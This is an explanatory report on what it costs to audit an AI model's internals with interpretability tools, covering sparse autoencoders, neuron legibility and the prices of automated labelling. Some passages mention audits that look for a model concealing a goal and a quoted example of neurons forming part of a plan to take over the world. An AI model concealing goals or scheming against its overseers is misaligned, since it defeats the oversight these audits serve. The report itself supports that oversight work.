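# The cost of auditing AI models one at a time with interpretability tools, and whether automation can make it affordable

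## What a per-model audit involves and what sets its cost

A mechanistic audit examines the inside of a trained AI model to find out what its parts do and whether any of them gives cause for concern. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations that produce it. In ordinary testing, testers ask the model questions and judge its replies, so they learn only about the questions they thought of. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the field broader goals, including spotting signs of dangerous reasoning inside a model and predicting how it will act in untested situations, but they note that the field is still a long way from most of its goals.

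A per-model audit examines one model. When the developer trains a new one, the old findings are only guesses about it until someone checks them again. Cost is a practical obstacle because at least part of it recurs with each release.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. The steps use a fixed set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. They also produce temporary numbers called activations, which change with the input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it takes on for a given piece of text. Researchers can read all the weights and activations exactly, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

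The rest of this report uses Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google DeepMind released in 2024, as its running example. According to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has about 9.24 billion weights in 42 layers, and each layer passes 3,584 numbers per token to the next.

Auditing a model by writing down what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in very small networks. On this account, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a combination of neurons instead of its own neuron.

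In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 on its own seems to respond to cats and chairs for no reason, although the code as a whole is orderly. Such a code can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 3,584 neurons can form about 6.4 million pairs. But a text about a cat on a chair switches on all three neurons, so it also looks like a text about bread. The code works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, so that such collisions are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* infers that frequent or safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions, which would help auditors if measurements confirmed it.

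A feature is a direction in the activations (a particular combination of neurons) that ideally stands for one concept. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It fires on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model's replies centred on the bridge. This result matters more than what the feature fires on, because it shows that the feature helps produce the output and doesn't just accompany the topic.

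A model's features are not marked, so researchers need a tool to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the model's activations as a few active features from a very large set, called the dictionary, and rebuilds the activations from those features. If $x$ is the list of activations, the encoder computes $f = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and the decoder computes the approximation $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength. Training, covered in the next section, finds the values of $W$ and $b$.

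One sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B turns the 3,584 numbers at each token into 131,072 feature values, of which about 51 on average are above zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that feature 157 makes the model produce words connected with reputation, but they found no simple description of the texts that activate it. An auditor who studied only those texts would have judged the feature uninterpretable.

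*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes dictionaries of this width for all 42 layers. The running example uses one per layer, from the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to), which makes 42 × 131,072 = 5,505,024 features, or about 5.5 million. The paper also covers dictionaries trained at two other places in each layer, and counting those would triple the figure.

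A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task, with an account of what each does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses the example of the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. It consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The first head, called a previous-token head, records at "Lovelace" that the word before was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the other head, called an induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. An account of a circuit has to cover each part and the links between them, so it is longer than the single phrase that labels a feature.

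### Why the work recurs

Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different ones end up with different internals even if everything else is the same. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed only in the random seed. They found that between 1 and 5 percent of neurons fired on the same inputs across copies. Changing the seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a model, so a new generation with new data and a new design presumably shares fewer neurons with the old one. Neurons are more stable within a single training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80 percent of the neurons shared across copies were still shared at later stages of training.

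Features look little better at first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained an SAE on the same model with a new random seed. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary as wide as those in the running example, the two runs shared only 30 percent of their features. The list of features to explain therefore depends partly on chance.

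Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that make this somewhat less worrying. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 percent of the other runs. The features that came back nearly every time carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Those that almost never came back tended to track surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little harm. The 75 percent figure is probably too high for larger models, though, because these dictionaries were an eighth as wide as the Llama one, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow. The average may also be little comfort to an auditor looking for something that rarely fires, because the unstable features fire less often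 than the stable ones.

The evidence that circuits carry over from one model to another is mixed. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, with nine seeds each. The heads appeared at around the same time in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied a good deal more than their timing. An auditor can therefore expect such a head in the next model but still has to find it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on a standard similarity scale from 0 to 1, different models scored 0.875 in the layers before they settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Findings about how models take in text should therefore carry over, but findings about reasoning in the late layers, which bear most on behaviour, probably won't.

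The same work found that single heads influenced the answer far more in models with ordinary multi-head attention than in models with grouped-query attention, where heads share some of their parts. Most published circuit studies used models with ordinary multi-head attention, but Gemma 2 9B uses grouped-query attention.

Some audit work may carry over between closely related models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them, and presents a method that uses one model's circuit to predict another's without a full search. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked nearly as well on its chat version, judged by the effect on next-token prediction. For the next generation,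 Gemma 3, Google built a new set of tools called Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. Trott complains that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model holds for another, and without them it is safer to check again.

### Three scopes of audit

The amount of checking depends on what the auditor wants to know. The most ambitious audit maps the whole model. It takes the three steps that Sharkey and colleagues list for any reverse engineering (break the object into parts, describe each part, test the descriptions) and applies them to every unit. The auditor doesn't have to guess beforehand what might be wrong, but this approach wastes effort, because a great many of the 5.5 million features will concern punctuation, grammar and place names.

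A narrower audit answers only one question, such as whether the model conceals a goal. The auditor collects texts in which concealment ought to show and reads only the units active there. This leaves far fewer units to read. If every layer of Gemma 2 9B had 51 active features per token, as the layer-32 dictionary does, about 2,100 would be active on any one token. But the answer is reliable only if the texts cover the situations in which concealment could appear. Astral Codex Ten raises the same problem with linear probes, which are simple detectors for a chosen concept, because the researchers' examples never include every context in which the concept appears.

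The third option, which researchers call model diffing, is to compare the model with one already audited and study only what has changed. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features of the base model and adds a few new ones for chat. If so, an auditor of the chat version could concentrate on the new features and those whose weight has changed. However, this approach won't catch anything the earlier audit missed, and for a model trained from scratch there may be no audited model similar enough to compare.

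### The cost formula

The same sum applies to all three scopes:

Cost per model = cost of the units + number of units × (cost of a label + cost of checking it) + human hours × wage

Yearly cost = cost per model × number of releases

The units are the parts of the model the auditor sets out to explain, whether neurons, features or circuits. Neurons come with the model. Features require a dictionary, which can take a lot of computing to make. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20 percent of the computing that went into training GPT-3 to make theirs, which cover all of two Gemma 2 models and part of a third. A label is a short description of what a unit responds to or causes, now usually written by a language model. Human hours go into choosing the questions, reading whatever the automatic steps flag, and deciding what it means.

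Paulo and colleagues give prices for the middle term. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B, labelling costs about $200 per million features, and checking the labels with their cheaper main method costs $588 per 100,000 features. For the 5.5 million features in the running example, labelling would cost roughly $1,100 and one round of checks $32,400. Checking costs more largely because it uses about 17,000 tokens of text per feature, while labelling uses some 1,300 tokens of examples. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the checker would raise the cost of checking to about $300,000. Having people do this work would be too expensive, since a single reader would need about 46 working years even at an assumed and optimistic pace of one minute per feature.

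Units cost more in a larger model, because it has more layers and longer lists of activations to train dictionaries on. A larger model also has more units, although the number depends partly on the chosen dictionary width. With the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have 16,384 features each, the same 42 layers yield about 690,000 features, and the cost of labels and checks falls to an eighth. The price of a single label hardly depends on the size of the audited model. Examining more behaviours takes more human hours and, when the audit starts from questions, adds more units. Auditing every release multiplies all these costs by the number of releases, although the total is lower when some releases are fine-tuned versions of others and can share a dictionary.

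### Three positions on the cost

One conclusion researchers could draw from these figures is that automation makes audits cheap, because the largest cost in a manual audit falls to a few cents per unit or less if language models write and check the labels.

Checking labels also keeps audits expensive, because a plausible label is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still received plausible labels.

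Only a theory that holds across models can spread the cost of auditing over many of them. Gurnee and colleagues describe a "periodic table" of circuits that auditors could consult for each new model. They argue that if mechanisms recur from model to model, slow manual analysis is worthwhile, and if mechanisms don't recur, the effort is better spent on automated methods. They found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur, which favours automation. Features and circuits may recur more often, but this is still an open question.

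## Choosing the units to explain and paying for the compute

An auditor can label a model's existing neurons, or train a dictionary and label the dictionary's features instead. Neurons need no extra training, and they are parts of the real model. A dictionary only approximates the model and usually has to be trained one layer at a time, and an auditor who works from it will miss anything it fails to reproduce. Most researchers have accepted these drawbacks because they thought neurons were unreadable. Since October 2026 they have been arguing about whether that was a mistake.

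The neurons in Gemma 2 9B are the hidden units of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each of the 42 layers has one MLP, which expands the 3,584 numbers of the residual stream into 14,336 hidden units and then compresses the result back to 3,584. That makes 602,112 neurons in all, and each one adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Attention heads, which do the rest of each layer's computation, have no neurons, so an auditor who reads only neurons learns about the heads only indirectly. A dictionary for the residual stream covers what both the heads and the MLPs add to it.

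### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their rebuilt values. In the second term, $S(f)$ uses the feature strengths $f$ to measure how much of the dictionary is in use on a token, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises this.

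Without the second term, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly in countless ways, nearly all of them meaningless, because a dictionary has far more features than the layer has activations. The penalty leaves only the solutions that use a few features at a time. Nothing in the loss rewards features that make sense to people. Researchers hope that a code with few active features will match concepts, but they can only check this after training.

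Designers differ over $S(f)$. Early designs used the sum of the feature strengths, but this pushes every strength down during training, so the dictionary understates how strongly a concept is present. The autoencoder can also lower this penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, so designers have to fix the columns' length. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope instead penalizes the number of active features and gives each feature its own threshold, below which it outputs zero. OpenAI's 2024 method drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest features on each token.

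There is no single correct setting of $\lambda$ (or $k$), because fewer active features are easier to read but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Teams therefore usually train several versions and let users pick, which multiplies the training cost.

### The bill for Gemma 2 9B

To make the dictionaries, the auditor runs the model over a large body of text, records the activations at each layer, and trains one autoencoder per layer on the recordings.

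With 3,584 activations and 131,072 features, the encoder has about 470 million weights. The decoder has the same number, and the remaining parameters add well under a million, so one layer's autoencoder has about 0.94 billion parameters. The autoencoders for all 42 layers have about 39.5 billion, more than four times the 9.24 billion weights of the model under study.

As a rough rule, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training one takes about six. Suppose the auditor uses 8 billion tokens, in line with Google DeepMind's practice for dictionaries of this width. One pass of Gemma over them yields the activations for every layer and takes about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training the 42 autoencoders takes about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$, some thirteen times as much. Assuming an Nvidia H100 processor performs $3 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations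 a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the whole job takes about 1,900 hours and costs a little under $5,000. Training the autoencoders at five settings of $\lambda$ would raise the total to about $22,000.

The estimate leaves out failed runs and engineers' time, but it is plausible. The whole Gemma Scope suite, which covers several models with many widths and settings, took roughly a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At the same speed and rental price, that would cost roughly $150,000.

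Storage can cost more than computation. Activations for eight billion tokens, at 3,584 numbers per token and two bytes per number, take up 57 terabytes per layer, or 2.4 petabytes for all 42 layers. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $48,000 a month. The auditor can avoid this by training all the autoencoders at once while the model runs, but then the processors need about 470 gigabytes of memory to hold the autoencoders' 39.5 billion parameters and the two running averages that the usual training method keeps for each parameter. Running the model again for each layer avoids both the storage and the memory requirement, but it takes more computing than training the autoencoders does. Storing the activations makes sense mainly for a team that will use them many times, as Google DeepMind did with the roughly 20 petabytes it saved for Gemma Scope.

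### Dictionaries for larger models

In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. When it replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 percent of the features in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired on a large sample of text, so much of the money spent on it was wasted. The researchers also found features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, though the model could name all of them when asked. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the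 model has, and that finding all of them in every layer would probably take much more computing than training the model had.

Anthropic's researchers found that a concept tends to get its own feature in a dictionary only if it occurs often enough, and that one appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. For Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of that size would have about 7 trillion parameters per layer, nearly 800 times as many as the whole model. Dictionaries are therefore weakest at helping an auditor find things the model does rarely, and making them larger is a slow way to fix that.

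Open releases have grown since then anyway. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of stored data, around five times as much as its predecessor, and over a trillion trained parameters. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse dictionaries, lists Qwen Scope, a set that Alibaba made for its Qwen models. It also lists sets by individual researchers, including David Chanin's for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so people outside the big laboratories can do this work, at least on a modest scale. In May, for example, Adam Karvonen released a dictionary of about 65,000 features for layer 32 of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (Neuronpedia, 2026). One dictionary of that size at one layer is useful for experiments but would not support a full audit.

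### The claim that neurons are already legible

A proposal to do without dictionaries also draws its evidence from the same Qwen model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He has some standing to reopen the question because he co-wrote the 2020 study that made the polysemantic neuron famous.

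That study's best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

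Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a developing neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on words containing "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses that contained "pr" words once decoded, and on some Bengali that contained them in translation. On this view, a neuron's inputs look unrelated because the observer hasn't yet found what they share.

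A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* similarly suggested that a model's concepts may be simple but unfamiliar to people. The commenter's example was a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics could read the texts that activate it and miss the concept they share.

In recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can have different effects, so each neuron has two poles to explain. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent have not been explained so far. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

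These judgements about meaning depend on where the judge draws the lines. A pole with small offshoots can still count as having one main job, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the figures vary with the thresholds. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his team could explain only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an earlier model. With the help of modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four points either way, so chance explains little of the rise. But the 2023 criterion was stricter than having one main meaning, because a label counted only if a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations well.

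### Replies and further tests

The companion paper, which came out in November, states the claim in a form that others can test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that the descriptions predict when they fire. It tests the descriptions in several ways, including whether a reader can use them to simulate a neuron's activity or write new text that activates it. It also compares neurons with random directions, which is essential because plausible labels are easy to produce even for autoencoders trained on networks that have learned nothing.

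Sparsity matters because explaining neurons mainly by their strong activations is justified only if the weak ones have little effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

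The result comes from one model, and the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that it leaves out the effect of model size. Inneratom-ai took the same 2.9 percent as a budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to stay within it. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons, which leaves an auditor with more of them to follow.

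For audits that start from a question, this is a serious drawback. If Gemma 2 9B needed the same share of its neurons as the largest Gemma 3, about 129,000 neurons would matter on each token, against about 2,100 dictionary features. The comparison favours the dictionary, because its features rebuild the activations only approximately, but the gap is wide. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the more hopeful result that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Both findings can be true, because Arora and colleagues trace the neurons behind particular behaviours, while inneratom-ai counts all the neurons a model needs to predict text in general, including those for grammar and spelling. An auditor with a narrow question may need only the neurons behind the behaviour in question.

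Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also objects that, even if the 90 percent were exactly right, knowing what each neuron does on its own doesn't show what neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times account, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, so each neuron an auditor understands makes its neighbours easier to understand. He thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than mapping only the parts people worry about. He calls the strongest version of this view, that neurons are most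 of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

The most useful independent evidence so far comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which sampled cases of neurons contributing to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of them or fewer. In the paper's example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, and adds "John" in both cases. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The low rate supports Cammarata, but an auditor can't simply reuse the cheap existing labels, because they mostly describe what switches a neuron on.

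*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that readable neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Because the neurons needed no additional training or labelled data, an auditor with many models to examine might accept slightly worse detection.

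### What legible neurons would do to the cost

If Cammarata is right, the auditor doesn't need to train a dictionary and only has to run the model over text once to record when each neuron fires. The table compares this approach with Gemma Scope-style dictionaries of two widths for Gemma 2 9B. It assumes 8 billion tokens for every option, one setting of $\lambda$, and the prices that Paulo and colleagues report for labeling and checking features.

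| Units | Number | Computing | Labels | One round of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, wide dictionaries | 5.5 million | $4,700 | $1,100 | $32,400 | $38,200 |
| Features, narrow dictionaries | 0.69 million | $900 | $140 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Neuron poles | 1.2 million | $340 | $240 | $7,100 | $7,700 |

Neurons cost about a fifth as much as the wide dictionaries, mostly because there are fewer units to check. The narrow dictionaries cost even less than neurons. At this scale, coverage is a better reason to choose neurons, since nothing is lost in reconstruction and the list of units doesn't change with an autoencoder's random seed. The saving from not having to train an autoencoder should matter more for the largest models, where it is harder to arrange enough storage and memory.

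The neuron row is also the least certain, because it assumes that one short request to a language model is enough to label a pole. In Goodfire's method, agents investigate the neurons and write the descriptions. If an agent spent ten cents on each pole, labelling Gemma 2 9B would cost about $120,000, several times the total for the wide dictionaries. Cammarata expects labelling to get easier with size, because larger models learn narrower neurons that are simpler to recognise. That could lower the price per pole, but larger models also have more poles. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million, and nobody yet understands 2 to 4 percent of them, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000. An auditor looking for concealed behaviour would have to take any of these seriously.

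## Labelling features with a language model

An auditor who has trained a dictionary, or decided to work with neurons, has a list of numbered units without names. Researchers used to name units by reading the texts on which each one fired most strongly. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI gave most of this job to GPT-4. They showed it short texts with the neuron's activation on each token marked from 0 to 10, and asked it to complete the phrase "the main thing this neuron does is find".

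The team checked the labels with a test called simulation. GPT-4 received a label and some text without the activations, and predicted the activation at every token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the label was no help. Only 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons had labels that scored well.

A low score can mean that the label is poor, that GPT-4 is bad at simulating, or that the neuron has no short description. The method probably caused at least some of the failures. Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) that explainers struggled with long lists of tokens and numbers, so the researchers kept the text whole and marked the active words. Most later pipelines do the same.

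### From activations to a scored label

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline has three steps. The first is to run the model over 10 million tokens of general text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires. This costs less than $2 for Gemma 2 9B and its 42 wide dictionaries, on the hardware assumptions used above for training dictionaries.

About 15 percent of the features in the wide Gemma 2 9B dictionaries never fired on this small sample, and 30 percent fired on no more than 200 tokens. In the running example, that leaves about 830,000 features with no text to label them from. This is mostly due to the sample, since the share that never fired fell to 5 percent with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionaries, and to 1 percent with text closer to the training data. Running a billion tokens instead of 10 million would cost roughly $130, which is probably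 the best value in the whole process for an auditor worried about rare behaviour.

In the second step, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and writes one short description of the feature. Delimiters mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a list after each excerpt gives the strength of each activation. Paulo and colleagues expect this to work badly for features that depend on longer passages, and leave those features for future work. A feature that tracks whether a speaker has been hiding something throughout a conversation could easily be one of them.

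In the third step, a scorer receives the label and 100 new excerpts, some of which activate the feature. In detection scoring, it predicts which excerpts fit the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both scores are accuracies, and a random label gets about 0.5.

The choice of excerpts in the second step affects the label a good deal. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "buffer" in several senses and also on "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, its label described the concept of a buffer and scored 0.74 on detection. Excerpts from the whole range of activations produced a broader label that scored 0.93. But a broader sample can also hide the pattern. For a feature about food, it produced a vague label about prepositions and articles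 that scored 0.54, while the strongest excerpts produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. On average, sampling from the whole range did slightly better.

Other ways of spending more on the explainer made little difference. Showing it 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and showing it 60 didn't raise the score further. Asking it to reason step by step made it slower but not much better. Labels by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70, while those by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human labellers scored 0.75 or 0.76. By these scores, an auditor has little reason to buy a more expensive explainer for this one-shot method.

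These labels describe what switches a feature on. Paulo and colleagues have a second method for features like the "reputation" one in layer 32, which are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. They strengthen the feature at the end of ten prompts, list the next tokens whose probability rises most, and ask a small model to summarise the list as a label. To score the label, they generate text with and without the feature strengthened and measure how much better another model can guess the label from the first text than from the second. The audited model has to run many times because they have to search for the right strength for each feature.

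### The price of a label and the price of a check

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for three similar labelling methods. With GPT-4o-mini, at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, the methods cost $170 to $210 per million features, close to the $200 that Paulo and colleagues report. In the cheapest method, each request contained 483 tokens of instructions and worked examples and about 524 tokens of excerpts, and the label took about 30 output tokens. With the larger GPT-4o, the three methods cost $2,800 to $3,500 per million features.

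The $200 figure may be a little low for Llama 3.1 70B. Paulo and colleagues' scoring prices imply that they paid about 34 cents per million input tokens. At that rate, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature cost $435 per million features, not counting instructions, or about $2,400 for the running example. The difference hardly matters, because checking the labels costs much more.

The table gives the cost of scoring each feature on 100 excerpts. Embedding scoring, the cheapest method, uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each excerpt. The two rows for simulation differ in whether the scorer gives its predictions all in one pass or one token at a time.

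| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 million features, Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (own small model) | 4,000 | $50 | $50 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 | $32,400 | $303,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 | $37,200 | $341,000 |
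| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 | $198,000 | $1.7 million |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 | $1.0 million | $12.1 million |

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, since each misses different faults. Fuzzing and detection together cost about $70,000 with Llama, more than sixty times the $1,100 for writing the labels. Using 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, as Paulo and colleagues did in their own comparisons, would double the cost to about $139,000. The $12 million option exists because simulating in one pass requires the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of the best closed models don't supply.

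Much of the cost comes from sending the same instructions and examples with every request. The scorer judges five excerpts per request, so 100 excerpts take 20 requests, each with some 600 to 700 tokens of this repeated text and only about 160 tokens of excerpts. Many providers charge less for text repeated across requests. A 90 percent discount would reduce the cost of fuzzing and detection from $70,000 to about $26,000.

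Checking also takes more requests than labelling when a stronger model does the judging. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) made one request per feature to write a description and an average of 40 to test whether the feature had a recognisable pattern. The tests cost about 20 cents per feature with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so running them on the 5.5 million features would cost roughly $1.1 million.

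Token prices have changed less than one might expect. The bills Paulo and colleagues report work out to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jedryszek and Crook's bill works out to the same list price for Sonnet 4.6, although they paid half that because they submitted requests in batches. The next table gives prices for OpenAI's models from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). The last column shows what the same number of fuzzing and detection tokens would cost at each price.

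| Scorer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fuzzing and detection, 5.5 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $32,000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $0.80 | $42,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (implied) | $0.34 | $0.39 | $70,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $1.00 | $4.00 | $212,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, batch (implied) | $1.50 | $7.50 | $322,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (implied) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $644,000 |
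| GPT-5.4 | $10.00 | $40.00 | $2.1 million |

The estimates for the newer models are probably too low, since the token counts assume that the scorer answers with only a list of ones and zeros. Jedryszek and Crook's judge wrote about 460 tokens per answer, and it was much less accurate when its answers were cut short. On control features that each respond to a single amino acid, which should be easy to judge, it got 17 percent right with a limit of 16 output tokens and 97 percent right with a limit of 512. Jedryszek and Crook also underestimated the judge's output by a factor of 2.2, because they based the estimate on clear features and the judge writes much longer answers about unclear ones.

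### Spending more on each label

One way to improve labels is to write several and keep the best. Choi and colleagues did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, writing 25 candidate labels for each direction of each neuron. This helps because candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. Of five labels for one neuron in the last layer, one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The others mentioned technical terms, capital letters, official documentation or stability, and none scored above 0.28.

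Scoring 25 candidate labels with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to simulate activations directly from a label. They then trained the explainer on the labels that scored best. This brought the cost to about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 for all the neurons in the model they labelled. At the same price per neuron, labelling Gemma 2 9B would cost about $28,000. The labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. The best label's score follows a power law in the number of candidates, so an auditor can estimate in advance how much extra candidates would improve it.

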